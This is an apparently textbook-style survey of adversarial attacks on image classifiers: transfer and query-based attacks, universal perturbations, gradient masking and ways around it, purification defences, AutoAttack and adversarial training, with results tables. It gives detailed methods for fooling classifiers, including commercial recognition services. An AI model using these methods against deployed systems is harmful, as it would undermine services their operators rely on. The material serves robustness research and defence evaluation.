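A minimal perturbation leaves the wrong class barely ahead. In the linear example, DeepFool's perturbation, including its 2% overshoot, has a length of 0.204 and puts B ahead by only 0.02. Moving in the same direction to the limit of an L2 budget of 0.5 gives B a lead of 1.5. Blur or noise that reduces B's lead by 0.1 would therefore restore the original class in the first case, but B would still lead by 1.4 in the second.

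Saving an image rounds its pixel values, which can undo a minimal change. Carlini and Wagner's average untargeted change on ImageNet had an L2 length of 0.32, spread over 268,203 pixel values. If every value changed equally, each would move by 0.0006 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about a sixth of one step on a scale of 0 to 255, and rounding would restore the original image. Carlini and Wagner round the result and, if the attack no longer works, adjust pixel values one at a time until it does. They say this repair never failed, and they count an attack as successful only if it works after rounding.

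Larger changes are also more likely to cause errors in a different network. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the test images after minimal changes computed on the first were added to them. Enlarging the changes from an average of 0.062 per pixel to 0.1 raised this to 43%, while random noise of the same size caused errors on 2.7%.

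Carlini and Wagner get a similar effect by raising their confidence parameter $\kappa$. In a comparable MNIST experiment, the share of images that also fooled the second network rose steadily with $\kappa$ and was close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. When the second network was defensively distilled, reaching that share required $\kappa = 40$.

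## Perturbing images without access to the model's gradients

An attacker who can't compute the target model's gradients can compute a perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the target. Alternatively, the attacker can send altered images to the target and use its outputs to guide the search for a perturbation. Using a surrogate may require no queries to the target, but without queries the attacker gets no feedback when the perturbation fails.

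### Transfer between networks

A perturbation transfers if it also causes errors in a model other than the surrogate. Attackers can download a public network to use as the surrogate, or train one on similar images. They can also generate synthetic images, label them with the target model, and train the surrogate on those labels. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, note that this last approach works on MNIST, where images of the same digit look alike, but that nobody had yet shown that it works on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

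Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by computing minimal perturbations on one MNIST classifier and testing them on others. The table gives error rates on the training images, with one column for each classifier tested.

| Perturbation computed on | Average change per pixel | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, very strong penalty | Two layers of 100 units | Two layers of 200 units | Autoencoder features |
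|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, very strong penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

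Perturbations transfer very unevenly between models. Those from the 200-unit network caused errors on 20.3% of images in the 100-unit network, but only 6.6% in the other direction. Perturbations from the 100-unit network had no effect on the linear classifier with the strongest penalty, which already misclassified about a fifth of the original images. That classifier was the best surrogate, partly because its perturbations were more than twice as large as the others. Size doesn't fully explain this, because noise twice as large as that classifier's perturbations caused errors on only 5% of images in the 100-unit network.

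### Why perturbations overfit the surrogate

Repeated gradient steps find stronger perturbations against the surrogate than a single step does, but these perturbations often transfer less well to other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked Inception v3 with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and tested the resulting images on Inception v4. FGSM, which takes one step, succeeded on 72.3% of images on Inception v3 and 28.2% on Inception v4. Ten signed gradient steps succeeded on 100% on Inception v3 and 22.8% on Inception v4.

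Dong and colleagues explain that different networks have similar decision boundaries around an image, but each has its own small, irregular regions where the class changes. A search that follows one network's gradient closely can end in such a region, and the perturbation then fails on other networks. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. In their experiment, the perturbations gradually became less successful on other networks as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

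Their remedy is momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one:

$$g^{t+1} = \beta g^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, c)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t, c)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values keeps steps with large gradients from dominating the running total. The decay factor $\beta$ sets how much of the earlier total is kept at each step, and transfer was best at about $\beta = 1$, which keeps all of it. The step size $\alpha$ is the perturbation budget divided by the number of steps, so the change to the image can't exceed the budget.

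Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient entries over five steps are 3, 2, −1, 2 and −1, in arbitrary units. Without momentum, the pixel's value goes up, up, down, up and down, and ends one step above where it started. With momentum and $\beta = 1$, the running totals are 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5. These are all positive, so the value goes up at every step and uses the whole perturbation budget.

Momentum raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and on ResNet-152 (a network with a different design) from 16.2% to 35.6%. The search still succeeded against the surrogate on every image. Dong and colleagues attribute the gains to the steadier direction. They acknowledge that momentum also increases the perturbation's L2 length, as in the five-step example, and their comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

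Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, instead alter the image before computing each gradient:

$$x^{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(T(x^t), c)\big)\Big)$$

$T$ leaves the image unchanged half the time. Otherwise it enlarges the image from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 329 by 329, then adds a randomly placed black border to make it 330 by 330. This steers the search towards perturbations that still work after small shifts and rescaling, and away from those that need every pixel in exactly the right place. Applying $T$ more often improved transfer further but made the attack weaker on the surrogates.

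Attackers can also use several surrogates at once. Dong and colleagues average the logits of $K$ networks, with weights $w_k$ that sum to one, and compute the cross-entropy loss from the result:

$$z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z^{(k)}(x)$$

Attacks that used momentum and one of three surrogate models fooled Inception v3 between 53.6% and 69.8% of the time, depending on the surrogate. Using all three surrogates together raised the success rate to 87.9%. Averaging the surrogates' probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging their losses gave 81.9%.

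The next table shows results from Xie and colleagues, who combined the three methods with a budget of 15/255. The single surrogate is Inception v3. The "hardened" target is an Inception-ResNet v2 trained with Tramèr and colleagues' method, which uses perturbed images from other networks. Every network classified all the original images correctly.

| Attack | Inception v4, one surrogate | Inception v4, six surrogates | Hardened network, one surrogate | Hardened network, six surrogates |
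|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.5% | not tested | 3.6% | not tested |
| Repeated signed steps | 14.8% | 36.4% | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| With random resizing | 35.5% | 67.9% | 2.8% | 30.4% |
| With momentum | 36.6% | 65.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| With both | 63.9% | 80.6% | 7.0% | 39.4% |

The rise from 7.0% to 39.4% on the hardened network is due both to the number of surrogates and to having some much closer to the target, since two of the six had been hardened in the same way. Success rates also depend heavily on the setup. Momentum with a single Inception v3 surrogate succeeded on 36.6% of images here and 48.8% in Dong and colleagues' experiment, although the target was the same and the budgets were almost equal.

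Xie and colleagues report that using both methods gave an average success rate of 73.0% against six defences and baseline networks from a 2017 competition. Momentum alone, the method that had won the competition, averaged 66.4%. Three of the six networks were also surrogates. On the other three, the average was 51.4% with both methods and 35.7% with momentum alone.

These experiments used convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. Earlier studies had no common test, so *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) surveys more than a hundred transfer attacks and compares them under identical conditions on both kinds of network.

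*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, were much better surrogates than convolutional networks when the targets included Mixer and ResMLP, which are neither transformers nor convolutional networks. It suggests that this is because transformers extract information from images differently. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that random resizing, long treated as helpful with any surrogate, reduces transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' results with six surrogates, since at least half of those had ordinary training.

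### One perturbation for many images

An attacker can also compute a single perturbation in advance and add it to any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build one from a set of sample images, starting with a perturbation $v$ of zero:

1. Add $v$ to the next image in the set. If the predicted class changes, go on to the following image.
2. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the image across the decision boundary.
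3. Add that extra change to $v$, and project $v$ back to the budget if it has become too large.
4. Go through the set repeatedly until $v$ changes the predicted class of enough images.

Suppose each image has two pixel values, and adding $v = (v_1, v_2)$ changes the class of image A when $v_1$ is at least 2, of image B when $v_2$ is at least 1, and of image C when $v_1 + v_2$ is at least 4. Starting from $v = (0, 0)$, the smallest change that works for image A gives $(2, 0)$, and the smallest further change that works for image B gives $(2, 1)$. For image C, $v_1 + v_2$ must still increase by 1, and the shortest way to do that is to add $(0.5, 0.5)$. The result, $(2.5, 1.5)$, changes the class of all three images.

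Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images with an L-infinity budget of 10/255, then tested them on 50,000 other images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes, including images the network had already misclassified.

| Computed on | Same network | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
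| VGG-19 | 77.8% | – | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.8% | – | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | – |

A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the predicted class of more than 30% of new images on GoogLeNet. Most of the altered images ended up in a few dominant classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the image space.

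One perturbation can change the predicted class of so many images because the directions to their nearest decision boundaries are related. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the direction of the smallest perturbation that changed CaffeNet's prediction for each of many images, then found the 100 directions that best summarised them. A random combination of these 100 directions changed the predicted class of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an ordinary random perturbation of the same L2 length and 85% for the universal perturbation.

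### Searching with the model's scores

An attacker who sees the score of every class can tell whether a change to the image has raised the loss. In principle, the attacker could use these scores to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, but a single estimate for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 150,000 queries.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoid estimating gradients. They make random changes and keep the ones that help. With an L-infinity budget, the procedure is:

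1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by the full $\epsilon$, at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, pick at random whether its values in the square will be $\epsilon$ above or $\epsilon$ below the original.
3. Query the model, and keep the new square only if the logit margin has fallen.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares, and stop as soon as the predicted class changes.

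With a limit of 10,000 queries, each square covers 5% of the image at first, and this share halves eight times during the run. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the squares' sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3.

Squares suit convolutional networks because the filters in the first layer respond to small square patches. A 6 by 6 square of altered pixels completely covers a 3 by 3 filter at 16 positions, while a 12 by 3 strip with the same area does so at only 10. On ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average when it altered squares and 401 when it altered the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs.

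On 1,000 ImageNet images, with each pixel value changed by at most 0.05 (about 13/255), the Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16. Successful attacks took an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries respectively. The earlier attack with the lowest average needed about two to three times as many. For VGG-16 the median was one query, so the initial stripes were enough to change the predicted class for at least half of the images.

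Random search can also compete with gradient-based attacks when gradients are hard to use. Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, reduced accuracy on the Mądry group's MNIST network to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack. That took up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries per image. In a test of the same group's MNIST training with an L2 budget of 2.0, a single run of 10,000 queries reduced accuracy to 16.7%, while PGD with 100 restarts reduced it to 59.8%.

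### Searching with labels alone

If the model returns only the predicted class, most small changes to an image produce no visible response. Brendel and colleagues therefore start their Boundary Attack from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and move towards the original:

1. Start from random noise that the model places in any class other than the original's. For a targeted attack, start from a picture of the target class.
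2. Move a short distance in a random direction that keeps the distance to the original the same.
3. Query the model. If the image has returned to the original class, undo the move and try another direction.
4. Otherwise, move slightly towards the original and query again. Undo this move if it restores the original class.
5. Adjust the two step sizes to how often the moves succeed. Stop when the step towards the original has shrunk almost to zero.

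The sideways moves follow the boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half of these random moves leave the image misclassified. A much lower share means the boundary curves within that length, so the attack shortens the step.

The sizes in the table are median L2 lengths, converted from the squared change per pixel value that Brendel and colleagues report. The computation is an average over 20 images for ResNet-50.

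| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Computation on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 | not given |
| DeepFool | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 7 predictions, 37 gradients |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 16,000 of each |
| Boundary Attack | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1,200,000 predictions |

The Boundary Attack found changes about as small as DeepFool's without using gradients. It needed over a million queries to do this, but far fewer were enough to produce a change that people could hardly see. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues used about 10,000 queries to turn a picture of a Dalmatian into one that looked like a cat but that the network still classified as a Dalmatian.

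Brendel and colleagues also attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, which hides a network's gradients but still lets an attacker see its predicted labels. The perturbations they found for distilled networks were about 8% longer than for an ordinary network on MNIST and 50% longer on CIFAR-10. They conclude that distillation doesn't significantly increase robustness, though Carlini and Wagner also needed larger perturbations for the distilled network on CIFAR-10.

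Finally, Brendel and colleagues tested two commercial models that identify brands and celebrities, both from Clarifai, an online image recognition company. Some changes were as small as on ImageNet networks, but most were far larger, typically 8 to 25 steps per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. Some of these images had slightly visible noise. The researchers selected the test images themselves and show only five per model, so the experiment proves that the attack can work on such a service but doesn't measure how often it does.

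Later methods try to use each query better. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) criticises the Boundary Attack for relying almost entirely on random sampling and ignoring what earlier queries revealed. Ray-search methods instead measure how far the boundary lies from the original image $x$ in a chosen direction $d$ of length one:

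$$r(d) = \min\{r > 0 : \text{the predicted class of } x + r d \text{ is not } c\}$$

They then look for the direction with the smallest $r(d)$. An attacker can estimate the distance by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the boundary. If the interval is 10 units long, ten queries narrow it to about 0.01. This turns yes-or-no answers into a number that the search can lower gradually. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the same objective but searches only a finite set of directions.

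Other attacks search in fewer dimensions. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that use one network to compress the image into a much shorter vector, search for a change to that vector, and use another network to turn the result back into an image. *GuidedRay* (2026) gives the attacker one or more pictures of the target class to start from. It also limits both the size of the perturbation and the number of queries, so a small enough change found after the query limit counts as a failure.

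### What each kind of access costs

The table compares attacks on two ImageNet networks of the same family. An L-infinity budget implies a maximum L2 length, so all the perturbations can be compared on one scale.

| What the attacker uses | Target | Queries per image | L2 length of the change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate, momentum and resizing | ResNet-152 | 0 | up to 30 | 47.9% |
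| Six surrogates, momentum and resizing | ResNet-152 | 0 | up to 30 | 70.9% |
| Universal perturbation from VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 0 | up to 15 | 58.0% |
| Scores (Square Attack) | ResNet-50 | 616 on average | up to 5 | 99.3% |
| Labels (Boundary Attack) | ResNet-50 | 1,200,000 on average | 0.12 (median) | misclassified from the start |

The gap between the Square Attack's 616 queries and the Boundary Attack's 1,200,000 exaggerates the value of seeing scores. The Square Attack stops once it finds a misclassified image with a perturbation of length at most 5, whereas the Boundary Attack keeps shrinking the perturbation until it can hardly improve, at a length about 40 times smaller. Much of that extra effort would be wasted on a service that accepts only ordinary image files, because saving the file would round away such a small change.

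An attacker using a surrogate needs a larger change and can't be sure that it works. One query to the target per image would show whether it does, and further queries can improve a perturbation that failed. Some attackers use the surrogates' gradients to narrow the directions they search with queries. This takes fewer queries, but Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the query count leaves out the computation needed to train the surrogates, which is especially large for ImageNet.

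## When the search fails: hidden gradients and robustly trained classifiers

When an attack finds no adversarial image within the budget, either none exists or the search failed to find one. The person running the attack can't tell which from the result, because the image is correctly classified in both cases.

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack changes the predicted class of 40 of those 90. The measured robust accuracy is 50%. If the attack missed adversarial images that exist for 30 of the other 50, the true robust accuracy is 20%.

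### How a defence can hide its gradients

In a network with gradient masking, the gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial images, although such images still exist. Very large logits can cause this by making the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero, as happened with defensive distillation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes found in published defences: steps with no useful derivative, randomness, and long chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

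Rounding has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A value of 0.53 becomes 0.5, as do 0.52 and 0.54, so a tiny change has no effect and the derivative is zero. Yet a budget of 8/255 lets the value rise to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The classifier's input therefore changes by 0.1, more than three times the budget.

Athalye and colleagues get around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They compute the loss with the real defence in place, but when they compute the gradient, they replace the troublesome step with a smooth one that has similar outputs. If the step $g$ changes the image only slightly, the replacement can be a function that returns its input unchanged:

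$$\nabla_x L(g(x), c) \approx \nabla_u L(u, c)\,\Big|_{\,u = g(x)}$$

In the rounding example, suppose the classifier receives 0.5 for this pixel and the loss would rise if that value increased. The attacker then raises the pixel from 0.53, even though the true derivative is zero, and a few small steps take it past 0.55. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

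Thermometer encoding, one of the defences they tested, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding was meant to stop the network from behaving linearly, but its sudden jumps also remove the gradient. Its creators measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0% with BPDA.

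Long chains of computation cause trouble because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, only about $10^{-30}$ of it is left. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to make each image more probable before classification, which takes many steps. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack that differentiates through all of them as too difficult, but BPDA doesn't need to differentiate through them.

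These defences came from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. For five of the nine, they report both the original accuracy and the accuracy they measured. The table lists these five and adds training on PGD perturbations, whose original accuracy comes from Mądry and colleagues.

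| Defence | Data | Accuracy measured by its creators | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% (of images first classified correctly) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Training on PGD perturbations | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
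| Training on perturbations from an earlier network | CIFAR-10, half the budget | 16% | 15% |

The last two did not hide their gradients, and their original figures held up. The count of seven is slightly harsh, because one of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial images that its creators hadn't intended as a defence.

Defense-GAN, the defence that partly survived, replaces an MNIST digit with the closest image that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among the model's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, which disturbs the perturbation, and their best attack succeeded on 45% of images. They attribute its failure on the other 55% to this imperfection, but a better attack might still exist.

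### Averaging over random choices

A randomised defence changes the image or the network a little each time it runs, so the attacker's gradient changes too. Suppose the loss gradient for one pixel is $+2$ in 70% of runs and $-2$ in the other 30%. A single run gives the wrong sign 30% of the time, but if the attacker averages ten runs, the average has the wrong sign in only about 5% of cases and is zero in about 10%.

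Expectation over transformation (EOT) applies this averaging at every step of the search. If $t$ is a random transformation, the attacker raises the average loss over all its possible outcomes. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so $k$ random draws give an estimate:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x), c)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x), c)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_j(x), c)$$

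One of the ICLR defences, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of the network's units in each run. Its creators had tested it only against attacks that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a budget of 0.031. Accuracy stayed below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

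The resizing defence uses nearly the same random transformation that helps perturbations transfer between networks. Its creators had tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and said that attacking many more patterns was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues explain that this attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. When they drew new patterns at every step, the perturbations worked on all of them.

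### Purifying images with a diffusion model

Newer purification defences use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The defence adds random noise to the incoming image, removes it with the diffusion model over many small steps, and gives the result to the classifier. (People can also use purification to remove protective perturbations from images.) With $\epsilon_0$ as random Gaussian noise and $a$ as a number between 0 and 1, the noisy image is

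$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\;\epsilon_0$$

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that most of the protection comes from randomness. The usual explanation is that the noise drowns out the perturbation and the diffusion model then removes both. The team tested two versions of the defence on CIFAR-10. One adds fresh noise at the start and during the removal steps, while the other is random only at the start.

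They then gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use. An attacker who knew the starting noise could defeat nearly all the protection of the version that is random only at the start. The version with noise in both stages kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the removal-stage noise. If the starting noise really erased the perturbation, knowing it in advance shouldn't have helped so much, and the two versions should have done about equally well.

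Real attackers rarely know the random numbers, though they might if they learned the seed of the random number generator. Attackers who don't know the numbers can use EOT. The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD for four purification defences.

| Defence | No attack | One random draw per step | Ten draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26% | 69.04% | 55.96% |
| GDMP | 91.80% | 53.13% | 40.97% |
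| Noise in both stages | 85.94% | 60.25% | 47.27% |
| Noise only at the start | 88.38% | 54.59% | 42.19% |

Averaging ten draws lowers every figure by 12 to 13 percentage points, so tests with a single draw overstate the robustness. Some of the remaining robustness may be real, because an attacker who can't predict the noise needs a perturbation that works for most draws. Liu and colleagues found that the loss rises steeply in the best direction for a known set of random numbers, but much less along the averaged direction. In an adversarially trained network, by contrast, the loss stays fairly flat in all directions.

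### Signs of a misled search

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest the gradients are misleading:

- One gradient step works better than many.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack. Perturbations transferred from another network reduced an adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding to 67% accuracy, while its creators' white-box attack left 80%.
- Accuracy doesn't fall to zero with a very large budget. As Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same plain grey, which no classifier can label correctly for every class.
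- Random sampling finds adversarial images where a gradient search finds none.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

Some results described earlier match this list. In the study of election systems, some accuracy remained even when the perturbation budget allowed any image, and the Square Attack beat PGD by more than 40 points on an MNIST network tested with L2 perturbations.

A network can pass all five checks and still have hidden gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as proof, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list may not cover every case. The checks are still useful as a quick screen, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, runs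 some of them before its main attacks. One compares white-box with black-box results, with a discrepancy threshold of 0.15.

### AutoAttack and the re-testing of published defences

The best evidence that a search was misled is a different search that succeeds. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the weaknesses of its four attacks would not coincide:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, run once for 100 steps.
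- Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss, run against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- The targeted version of FAB, run against the same nine classes, which looks for the smallest change instead of the highest loss.
- The Square Attack with 5,000 queries, which uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Even attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images, so robust accuracy can be lower against all four than against any one alone. The attack settings are the same for every network, so a defence's creators can't choose weak ones by accident.

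The table shows robust accuracy for the Mądry group's two networks and three other CIFAR-10 defences, here labelled A, B and C.

| Network | Reported by its creators | Cross-entropy | Targeted ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry group, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Mądry group, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
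| A | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| B | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| C | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |

On network A, accuracy under FAB was 79.28%, the same as on unperturbed images, so FAB found no adversarial examples. The Square Attack was by far the strongest on network A but the weakest on network B. The attack with the ratio loss was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. The other attacks were behind the best by as much as 59 points (FAB), 70 points (Square) and 89 points (cross-entropy).

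Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one network, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and its creators had used PGD with 180 restarts. For networks with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and left out FAB because its images lie too close to the decision boundary. They cut accuracy by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

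Re-testing also changed the ranking of defences. One defence's reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, below the 44.04% of the older Mądry network it had seemed to surpass. Even so, AutoAttack can't replace an attack designed for a particular defence, because its creators fixed its methods before seeing that defence.

### Training as a contest with the attacker

Adversarial training aims to remove adversarial images from the budget instead of hiding them. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small on the original images. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

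$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, c)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the earlier sections, and the minimum outside is the usual training problem. In each training step, the developer runs PGD on a batch of images with the weights fixed, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Because the weights have changed, the developer has to start the attack again at the next step.

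For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies treating the perturbed images as fixed while updating the weights, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. If $\delta^*$ is the single worst perturbation, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of $L(\theta, x+\delta^*, c)$ with $\delta^*$ held fixed. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks aren't smooth everywhere and that PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in their experiments the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

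Training against a weak attack can produce a network that resists only that attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM and a large budget, the networks learned to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces. They did poorly on ordinary images and had no robustness to PGD. Thermometer encoding's creators also used a weak attack when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. They reported 80% accuracy, but Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, below the 47% that the Mądry group's training achieved without the encoding.

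Single-step training can still fail suddenly as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM, which takes one step from a noisy start, with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100. At the smallest of four budgets, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.7% for N-FGSM and 23.8% for PGD training. At the largest, it was 0% for N-FGSM and 4.1% for PGD training.

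Successful adversarial training changes the loss throughout the perturbation budget. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many starting points, the highest losses they reached were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. Robust networks are also less confident. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that they give the predicted class a probability of about 60% to 70% on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more.

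### Robust accuracies from 2017 to the current leaderboard

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported accuracies of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, which AutoAttack later lowered only slightly. By comparison, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network tested in 2026 had 94.78% accuracy on unperturbed images and 0% under AutoAttack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and records any later attack that lowers it further. Its top CIFAR-10 entry for a perturbation budget of 8/255, from 2024, correctly classifies 93.68% of unperturbed images and 73.71% under attack. On CIFAR-100 with the same budget, the top entry correctly classifies 75.22% of unperturbed images and 42.66% under the strongest recorded attack.

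MeanSparse, the runner-up in both lists, shows why the leaderboard needs the extra record. It adds an operation to each list's top network after training. Under AutoAttack, the modified networks scored higher than the originals, at 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100. Auto-PGD combined with BPDA then lowered those scores to 73.10% and 42.25%, slightly below the originals, so the apparent improvement came from AutoAttack's failure to find adversarial images that existed.

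Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 points since 2017, but the leaderboard has changed little recently. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench and found none for CIFAR-10 published after 2024. Progress may have stalled, or fewer researchers may be submitting their networks.

### What robust training costs

Bunzel also measured how much accuracy these networks lose on unperturbed images. The last column compares them with ordinarily trained networks, but only where Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same architecture.

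| Data and budget | Networks | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 points (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 points (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points (30 networks) |

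These differences are not due to adversarial training alone, because the networks come from different projects with different training methods. Some of the robust networks used additional data, which probably hides part of the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. The drop is also smaller for the best recent networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the L-infinity group average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier of any design.

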